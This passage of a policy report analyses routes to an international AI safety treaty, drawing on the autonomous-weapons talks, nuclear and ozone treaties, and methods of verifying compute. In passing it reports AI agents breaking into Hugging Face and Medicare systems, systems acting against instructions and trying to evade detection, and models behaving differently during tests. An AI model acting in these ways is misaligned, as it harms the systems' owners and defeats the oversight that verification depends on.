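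Civilian AI has so many uses that sponsors would have to narrow the treaty to a few duties, such as incident reporting. The cloning talks suggest that they should set this scope in the Assembly's mandate and leave stricter limits to a separate protocol. They should also find out before the first vote whether supporters of a wider ban would accept a smaller treaty, because in 2003 enough supporters of a wider cloning ban rejected a narrower treaty to block it.

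## The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014 governments have been discussing binding rules for AI weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, but they have not opened treaty negotiations. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write a text and left open whether it would be binding. A few states were able to delay the work this long because the talks run by consensus, though a different voting rule probably would not have brought those states into a treaty.

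### A forum where every state has a veto

An autonomous weapon uses sensors and a stored description of its targets to select what to attack after someone switches it on, so the operator may not know which target it will hit, or when (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a person decides what it attacks, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

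The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It works like a framework convention, with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

The convention has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government could let the others adopt one and stay out. Some governments prefer to block a protocol, perhaps because if most armies followed one, those still using the weapons would look like lawbreakers.

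The parties held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group is made up of state delegations, unlike the International Law Commission, whose members are independent lawyers. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) describes the first serious attempt to move to negotiations, at the convention's five-yearly review conference in December 2021. Most states wanted to start negotiating, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel did the most to stop them. The United States instead suggested two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, which few supported. The conference ended by giving the group ten days of meetings to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

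In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in CCW, 2025), without prejudging what kind of instrument that would be.

### The move to New York

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended in 2023 that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The Assembly has since adopted three resolutions, and its First Committee approved a fourth text in October 2026.

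| Text | For | Against | Abstained | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Asked the Secretary-General for a report |
| Resolution 79/62, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Set up informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| Resolution 80/57, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Urged the convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
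| First Committee draft, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Called for negotiations |

None of these texts started treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that resolution 79/62 did not open negotiations because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. The sponsors had more than enough votes to order negotiations anyway, but they probably held back because they wanted the military powers to take part.

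Russia raised a different objection in 2023, when its delegate complained that the Assembly's text would undermine the expert group in Geneva, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia could thus cite the Geneva group, where it had a veto, as a reason to keep the subject out of the Assembly, where it had none.

The large majorities did not win over the main opponents. The United States neither opposed the 2023 text in committee nor abstained on it, but it voted against resolution 80/57 two years later. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the other opponents as Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi, nearly the same group that opposed resolution 80/58 on military AI. India voted no in committee in 2023. It neither voted no nor abstained in 2025, but the advocacy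 group Lex International still counts it among the main opponents of negotiations.

China has repeatedly abstained. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. In 2021, China supported new law only on the use of autonomous weapons, which would have left it free to develop them.

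Support also shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. The October 2026 draft received 163 votes, but only about 100 countries pressed for regulation at the review conference the following month, according to Africanews. By September, 76 had said they were ready to move to negotiations.

### How the experts reached an agreed text

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to delegates. After twelve years, governments had agreed on the subject under discussion. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

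An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Like the ban on environmental warfare, this wording does not depend on a particular technology. The draft also states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any delegation could reopen a paragraph that the others considered settled.

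Belgium saw the danger before the last session. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the Belgian delegation warned against a "consensus spree" in which states kept deleting paragraphs until nobody objected. That is roughly what happened. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final report says that human control and judgment are necessary to comply with international law, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But it no longer mentions:

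- the design and development of the weapons
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability
- any field of international law other than the law of armed conflict

Even this weaker text attracted support. By September 2025, 42 states had called for negotiations based on the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The 76 states that wanted negotiations a year later included 70 of the convention's parties, or 55%, which would have been enough to start negotiations under majority rule.

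### The review conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the next review conference launch negotiations. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wanted the negotiations to last one year and produce binding rules. The United States proposed a five-year process that would lead to a non-binding instrument.

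The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same morning. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate, and without its agreement the parties could not adopt an agenda. The president of the conference, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, was still trying to resolve the dispute six hours later. The parties never reviewed how well states were carrying out the convention, which is one purpose of a review conference.

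Delegates argued for hours over a few words, including "negotiate", and finished after four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. Thöni said some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The expert group will do the work and recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

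Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, and he leaves office then without one. Nakamitsu said in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open". She urged governments to start work the following Monday.

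Campaigners were much less pleased. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, accused states of deciding that it was enough to keep talking. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

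The wording gives Nakamitsu a reasonable case. The experts had to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and formulate "elements" in 2023, but now they have to produce an instrument. The UN also uses "elaborate" for drafting treaties, as the Assembly did in 2019 when it created the committee that wrote the cybercrime convention.

The Assembly told the cybercrime committee to draft a convention, and that committee could adopt text by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The weapons experts have neither advantage, so they cannot recommend a binding protocol in 2028 unless the United States and Russia agree. If those two governments keep their present positions, the most likely result is a set of voluntary rules, so the campaigners are probably right about the outcome of this mandate.

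### Leaving the consensus forum

Supporters of a treaty could take the negotiation elsewhere and decide by majority. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reported that after the conference some observers and former military officials said states should prepare to consider a new process outside the present framework. Human Rights Watch had already proposed an independent process in 2021, like those that produced the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions.

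The landmine treaty is the more famous precedent. In May 1996 the parties to the weapons convention tightened its rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so the United States could not insist on exceptions. In December, 122 states signed as planned. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, have since withdrawn because they no longer felt safe without mines.

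Negotiating through the General Assembly would keep the talks inside the UN. The Assembly can quickly adopt a text that has been blocked elsewhere, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty at a UN conference. Five days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia, China and India abstained, and the United States voted in favour but never ratified the treaty.

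An Assembly vote on autonomous weapons would almost certainly succeed, even if it required a two-thirds majority, since 163 votes to 5 is about 97% of the votes cast for and against. But like the nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, the resulting treaty might leave out most of the armies it was meant to restrain. It could still influence them if it made autonomous attacks on people disreputable, or if allies who had joined refused to host or operate such weapons. It is difficult to judge whether such a treaty would be worth more than a voluntary text with American and Russian support, and the 76 states willing to negotiate do not seem to have decided.

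### What carries over to AI safety

Sponsors of an AI safety treaty have one advantage over the states that want rules on autonomous weapons: they have not yet committed themselves to a forum that works by consensus. In the Assembly resolution that starts the negotiations, they could provide for a vote if consensus fails. The resolution should also settle who may attend, since Russia used that question to hold up the agenda in Geneva. Opponents could argue that AI belongs in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, much as Russia insisted that weapons belonged with the expert group.

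The Commission would have avoided the deletions, at least for a while. It can decide by majority vote, as it did in April 2026 on the immunity of state officials. If it had drafted articles on autonomous weapons, it could have kept a requirement of predictability even if American or Russian members objected. Governments would then have fought over the same words later, but they would have started from the Commission's draft and commentary. That might have pressed the objectors harder to explain themselves, but it would not have given them a reason to ratify.

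The deletions are worrying because an AI safety treaty would need those provisions. Predictability and traceability are central to controlling an AI agent, and a text that did not cover development would leave out incidents like the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. The United States has now resisted this kind of language for weapons, where the case for human control is easiest to explain to the public.

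The lack of a definition only partly explains the long delay. States that did not want rules had little reason to agree on a definition, and the experts produced a text within three years once their mandate required it. But the missing definition let reluctant governments spend years in discussion without openly refusing a treaty. Defining "advanced AI" would give them even more to discuss, because a general-purpose model has no single function like attacking a target. A mandate limited to incident reporting would leave less room for this kind of delay.

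The comparison with an AI safety treaty is weakest on military demand. Armed forces already want autonomous weapons, and campaigners say that drones able to strike by themselves have appeared in some conflict zones. A government that accepted a ban would give up weapons it expects to use against an enemy. Reporting an AI accident involves no such sacrifice, and a system that escapes its developer's control may harm the developer's own country first. American opposition in Geneva is therefore stronger evidence that the United States would resist limits on military AI than that it would resist modest safety duties, though it has also rejected global governance of civilian AI.

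Russia would also matter less to an AI treaty. It has large armed forces and a veto in the Geneva talks, but it plays little part in building the most capable AI models. An AI treaty adopted by vote over its objections could therefore still work if the United States and China joined.

Autonomous weapons and AI safety also differ in how much international law already covers them. The law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Negotiators can build on those duties, but governments that oppose a weapons treaty can also argue that existing law is enough. No comparable body of international law covers the training of a powerful civilian model, so opponents of an AI safety treaty would find it harder to claim that the rules already exist.

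## Getting the leading AI states to join and checking compliance

The General Assembly cannot make any state join an AI treaty, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that stays out has no duties under it. Annalena Baerbock, who presided over the Assembly until September 2026, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible", according to Tech Policy Press. An AI safety treaty could work without many of them, but it would struggle without the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, which are competing with each other.

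### What the main governments have said

The United States has been the most direct in opposing international control of AI. When the Assembly appointed its scientific panel in February 2026, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", AP (2026) reported. She also refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. In September, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator" and that each country should make its own laws, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The day before, President Trump had told the Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" in a race it had to win, a belief that gives a government little reason to accept limits.

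The American refusal has some exceptions. The United States joined the consensus on a resolution about the security of information technology, according to its *Explanation of vote* from the Assembly's 2025 session, though the UN's rules of conduct for states in that field are voluntary. Trump also told the Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. Washington might therefore accept a narrow agreement against using AI to make biological weapons more readily than a general safety treaty.

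China wants the UN to lead on AI but has been vague about binding rules. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). Another text from the ministry calls for a governance framework and standards that "enjoy broad consensus". In April 2026 a Chinese envoy supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*Envoy*, 2026). The Irish Times describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework (*Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026).

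At the Security Council meeting that September, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation and cooperation in emergencies. He also accused "certain major Powers" of a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. None of these statements commits China to a limit on training or to foreign inspections. China risks little by supporting global rules while the United States rejects them, so nobody knows what China would accept in a real negotiation.

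Russia supports a role for the UN but wants national governments to keep control. According to Xinhua, its delegate told the same meeting that states should decide at the national level how humans control AI, and that international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Russia's UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for additional restrictions on military AI, 72news.ru reports. Russia's own AI resolution, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes it in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), contains no safety duties but opposes the "monopolization" of AI by a few countries and companies.

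The European Union already has binding AI rules of its own and has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. At the UN it has mostly defended the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Speaking for the bloc in August 2025, Denmark stressed the panel's independence and the participation of non-governmental groups, according to the United Nations. France went further in September 2026, when its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Joining a treaty could still take the EU years, because treaties that involve national powers usually need ratification by each of the 27 members as well as the EU.

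In February 2026, the Group of 77 and China asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI, according to the United Nations. The phrase could describe a treaty or a set of principles.

### The two-thirds vote in the US Senate

A US president would normally need the Senate's consent before ratifying the treaty. The Constitution requires approval by two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, that means 67 must approve, so 34 could block the treaty.

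In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although President Clinton had been the first leader to sign it. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small or concealed explosions. They also feared that the United States could not keep its weapons reliable without testing them. Senators would probably raise similar concerns about an AI treaty, asking whether China could cheat unnoticed and whether American companies would lose their lead.

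Two years earlier, the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26. That treaty has intrusive inspections, but the American chemical industry supported it, partly because it restricts trade with countries that stay out. The Senate attached 28 conditions, one of which bars inspectors from sending samples out of the United States for analysis. A later American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Senate might accept an AI treaty on similar terms, but China could then claim the same exceptions.

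Presidents can also make binding executive agreements, either on their own authority or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013 without a Senate vote because existing law let the government meet the convention's requirements. A treaty limited to incident reporting might qualify if Congress had first required companies to report. A licensing system for AI training would need new legislation, and senators would object strongly if a president tried to bypass them. Neither route guarantees the United States would stay, since presidents have also withdrawn from treaties the Senate approved.

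### Two nuclear treaties with opposite entry rules

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was easy to bring into force, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The General Assembly convened the conference that wrote it, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. The conference adopted the text in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021 after reaching the required 50 ratifications. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join. Supporters hope the ban will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, but the nuclear-armed states have continued to modernise their arsenals.

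The test ban that the US Senate rejected has the opposite problem. Governments negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where India blocked consensus in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it that September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. But the treaty still cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, have ratified it. India particularly disliked this requirement. Russia, China and Britain had insisted on including the states they thought most likely to test.

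By 2025, 178 states had ratified the test ban, but it lacked ratifications from nine of the 44 states that must all ratify before it enters into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified it. India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. North Korea alone can therefore keep the treaty from entering into force.

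Even so, the test ban may have restrained the nuclear powers more than the 2017 treaty has. In the 25 years after its adoption, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons. Several powers had stopped testing before 1996, so the test ban doesn't fully explain this restraint. The test ban also created a worldwide monitoring network that has operated for years, although inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

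An AI treaty that needs only a few ratifications to enter into force could end up like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is in force but which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Requiring ratification by every leading AI state would let any one of them keep the treaty from entering into force. Other treaties have tried conditions between these two.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Result |
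|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | 50 ratifications | In force in 2021, without any nuclear-armed state |
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 ratifications covering two thirds of world consumption | In force in 1989, now universal |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 ratifications, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's emissions | In force in 2005, without the United States |
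| Latin American nuclear-free zone (1967) | All states in the region and several outside powers, unless a state waives this for itself | In force between the states that waived it by 1969 |

A share of the world's AI computing power could replace the shares of consumption or emissions. A state with a share *s* of the total has a veto whenever the treaty requires more than 1 − *s*. Suppose the United States hosts 70% and China 15%. If the treaty required 50%, it could not take effect without the United States but could without China. Only a requirement above 85% would make both necessary. Naming the two countries would be clearer, because governments would argue over whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counted as American.

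Such a clause can also make one latecomer very powerful. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, offers the most useful model for AI. Each government that ratified it could choose to be bound at once or wait until everyone else had joined. Brazil ratified in 1968 but chose to wait, and was not bound until 1994. In an AI treaty, incident reporting could begin after perhaps 20 ratifications, while limits on training would apply only once both the United States and China had ratified, so that neither would have to restrict its companies while the other stayed out.

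### Using trade to draw states in

The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries to stay outside. Its parties had to stop importing the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-parties that could show they were complying anyway were exempt. From 1990, a fund helped developing countries pay to phase out the chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. South Korea, which exported many of the affected products, joined in 1992. The trade limits and the fund began so close together that it is hard to say how much each did to persuade countries to join.

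A ban on trade with non-parties puts more pressure on them as more countries join. If controls would cost a country *c* a year, its affected trade is worth *v* a year, and parties account for a share *m* of that trade, then the country gains by joining when *mv* is greater than *c*. With controls costing $2 billion and trade worth $10 billion, it would gain once parties accounted for more than 20% of its trade. But if a government thinks that controls would cost it more than all its foreign trade in AI is worth, no trade ban will persuade it. The Trump administration's talk of a race suggests that it holds this view.

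The United States was the largest producer of ozone-damaging chemicals and a leading supporter of the Montreal Protocol, so the protocol's trade limits worked against smaller holdouts. An AI treaty might have to use such limits against the United States.

Restricting access to chips is the strongest way to put pressure on most countries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and China has responded by trying to make its own. American companies also depend on foreign suppliers. A Taiwanese company manufactures most of their best chips, a Dutch one makes the machines needed to print them, and South Korean ones supply much of the memory. The suppliers' governments could in theory refuse to serve countries outside the treaty, but all three rely on American military support. Taiwan is also not a UN member, so the treaty would need a special clause to include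 it.

Restricting cloud access would be a weaker incentive to join. Parties could forbid their companies to rent large amounts of computing power to developers in non-party states. That might matter to a country without big data centres, but American companies own much of the world's cloud capacity and China has its own.

Market access is probably the best way to influence American companies, because they want to sell to Europe even if their government wants no treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, raises the possibility that "middle powers" could admit only AI agents that met certain standards. The treaty could extend the Montreal Protocol's exemption to companies, so that an American developer that accepted audits could sell to the parties even if the United States stayed out. That would protect customers and might weaken the companies' opposition at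 home. But the United States could retaliate with tariffs, and border checks wouldn't stop the spread of a model that anyone can download.

If a treaty made its parties' models less useful for legitimate work, users may also turn to suppliers outside the treaty. Hugging Face's co-founder told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company, it used a Chinese model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

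### What inspectors could check

Even willing governments would want to know whether their rivals were complying. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council in September 2026 for systems that would let states assess frontier AI and verify what others were doing, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Bengio's request is much easier to meet because nobody would have to let foreigners into a laboratory.

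| What to check | Possible method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity records and visits | The building does not reveal what the computers are doing |
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers and location checks | Smuggling and secret production |
| Training runs | Computer logs and saved copies of a partly trained model | Exposure of secrets, and little experience at full scale |
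| Company records | Audits, interviews and protected whistleblowers | The company controls most of the evidence |
| Finished models | Tests of dangerous abilities | A model may behave differently during a test |

Satellites are less useful for enforcing stricter compute limits, because smaller training runs are harder for inspectors to see from outside. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second. At 40% of that speed, it would complete about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 American homes. An intelligence agency would have a decent chance of finding that. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where two of the draft treaties begin their bans, would need only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, and could fit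 in an ordinary warehouse.

Inspectors could check a sample of the chips in a known data centre. If a banned run uses *N* chips and each chip has a probability *p* of being sampled, the chance of picking at least one of the run's chips is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a run on 320 chips and a 1% sample, the chance is about 96%. But this assumes that inspectors can recognise a banned run from one chip's records, which nobody has shown on a commercial scale with an operator trying to fool them. Sampling also misses any chip that inspectors don't know about, so an accurate count of chips matters more than a better way of reading their logs.

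An AI treaty that let governments declare their own data centres would need some way to investigate the ones they left out. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. In 1997 the agency approved a model agreement giving its inspectors wider access, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

### Who would check, and what lawyers cannot settle

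A new UN agency would be the most even-handed inspector, but the slowest to set up and probably the least welcome to the US government. National AI safety institutes already test models and could check one another's work, although a government might doubt an institute that reports to its rival. The United States and China could also inspect each other directly, as the Americans and Soviets did with missiles. That might suit the two governments, but other countries would have to trust their findings.

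Any inspector could leak valuable secrets. Someone who steals a copy of a trained model's parameters gets the product of an enormous investment. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a "security-transparency tradeoff" in which closer monitoring may reveal more sensitive information. Inspectors could work on sealed computers inside the data centre and leave with only a yes-or-no answer, but the host would worry about what the computers had recorded, and the inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with them.

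The Commission could draft much of the law on inspections, including rules on how much notice inspectors must give, when a government may refuse them, who is liable for a leak and what happens after a violation. It cannot determine whether a chip's location signal is easy to fake. It also cannot decide how much risk of cheating the United States and China should tolerate, because that depends on secret intelligence and on what each side expects to gain from a breach.

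The nuclear test ban treaty shows how to prepare the technical side of verification. In 1976, two decades before the treaty, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to design a worldwide system for detecting explosions. The group ran large international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, so negotiators could base the monitoring rules on equipment that had already been used. Governments preparing the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise held practice inspections at chemical plants, and the convention's verification annex is longer than its main text.

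The General Assembly could set up a similar group on AI on the day it referred the topic to the Commission. During the years of legal drafting, the group could run mock inspections at a few willing data centres. The UN's scientific panel could advise the group, but it only reviews existing research. American and Chinese engineers would have to take part, or neither government would trust the results. If the governments refused, sponsors would at least learn early that strict limits on training were not achievable.

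### Building AI agents to obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different way to secure compliance, in which a state would deploy AI agents that carry out its instructions unless an action would break a designated treaty. If an official told an agent to attack another country's power grid and the treaty prohibited this, the agent would refuse. States would agree on the treaty text and build it into the agents in advance, much as AI companies already train models to follow written principles. This is meant to let governments trust one another's agents without watching everything they do.

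The proposal might also stop agents from exploiting treaty loopholes that the negotiators missed. It could make a promise to share the benefits of AI more credible, because the agents would continue to carry it out after a government had lost interest. According to the article, the United States is among the states interested in using AI to support treaty compliance.

AI agents would have to interpret the law. Under the Vienna Convention, readers of a treaty start from the ordinary meaning of its words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Agents could apply those rules, or states could write special ones and set up a tribunal for disputes. But diplomats often choose vague words because they cannot agree on clear ones. Two agents might read "severe harm" differently, and a government could train its own agents to prefer readings that suit it.

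The paper also argues that a state should be responsible for what its AI agents do, under an updated reading of the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The Commission could contribute directly by drafting a rule on this for the new treaty. But the proposal leaves out agents that private companies deploy, so it would not cover the OpenAI agent that broke into Medicare. Governments could extend it to companies by law, but the United States would first have to pass such a law.

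A more basic objection is that developers cannot yet make agents reliably follow instructions. Bengio told the Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua. An agent that disobeys its developer might not follow a treaty either. Generals and spies would also hesitate to use an agent that might refuse an order in a crisis, especially if they suspected that the enemy's agents would not refuse.

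That suspicion would be hard to remove. A government could show foreign inspectors a treaty-following agent and run another one in secret, or retrain the approved agent after they left. Inspectors would need to check which model was running on the state's computers and whether anyone had changed it. Few governments would allow such checks on AI agents used by their military or intelligence services.

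## Other routes to a binding agreement

Governments could reach a binding agreement on AI without the International Law Commission. The Council of Europe has already produced an AI treaty, though not one on safety, and the United States and China have begun talks that might eventually lead to a treaty. The table compares the main routes. For routes that nobody has tried for AI, the times come from treaties on other subjects.

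| Route | Time to an adopted text | Who negotiates | Technical content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, then negotiation | 5 years at best, perhaps 15 | Experts, then all states | General duties | Binds states that ratify |
| Council of Europe convention | Adopted in 2024, after about 5 years | 46 members, 11 other states and the EU | General principles | Not yet in force |
| US–China bargain that others join | About a year once the two agree | Two governments, then the rest | Whatever the two can check | Could bind both on signature |
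| Treaty among willing states | 1 to 2 years | States that want it | Possibly strict | Binds members only |
| Ad hoc committee of the General Assembly | About 5 years | All states | Detailed, if experts take part | Binds states that ratify |
| Commission and negotiators together | Different for each part | Experts and all states | General duties and limits | Binds states that ratify |

### The Council of Europe's convention

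The Council of Europe set up a committee in 2019 to study whether an AI treaty was feasible, and a second committee took over in 2022, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). The Council adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. All 46 members took part in the drafting, along with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* adds that 68 representatives of civil society, universities, industry and international organisations were closely involved. China and India did not take part, and the Council had expelled Russia in March 2022.

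The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, Article 3 lets each government either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks those companies create. This choice was a compromise, because the United States and several allies had argued for leaving private companies out. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. A government can therefore join the convention without committing to much regulation of its AI industry.

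The exceptions matter even more for safety. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal system, and the portal held statistics rather than patient records, so the convention might not have covered the breach even if the United States had ratified it. Article 16 requires governments to consider banning uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, but each government decides which uses those are.

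The convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of which must be members of the Council of Europe. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from members. None of the EU's 27 states has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 Council members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In early December, the few recent notices on the front page of the Council's treaty office did not mention the convention.

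Some published accounts of the convention's status are wrong. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) stated that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The Dutch database lists none of these ratifications, and France has not signed.

Ratification may be slow simply because parliaments and ministries take time. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, also suggests a political reason. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will interpret it and monitor how they carry it out. Until then, governments can take credit for signing without that scrutiny. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a text with the form of a binding treaty that so far works mainly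 as a signal.

The members could add a protocol on advanced AI, but this would be an awkward way to bring in China. A state that did not help negotiate the convention can join only after it enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it. The Biden administration signed the convention for the United States, but its successor has shown no interest in ratifying it.

### A bargain between the United States and China

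A treaty that began with the two leading AI powers would avoid the Council of Europe's main weakness. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The current dialogue began in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. On 25 September the White House announced that it would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical, though the White House used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

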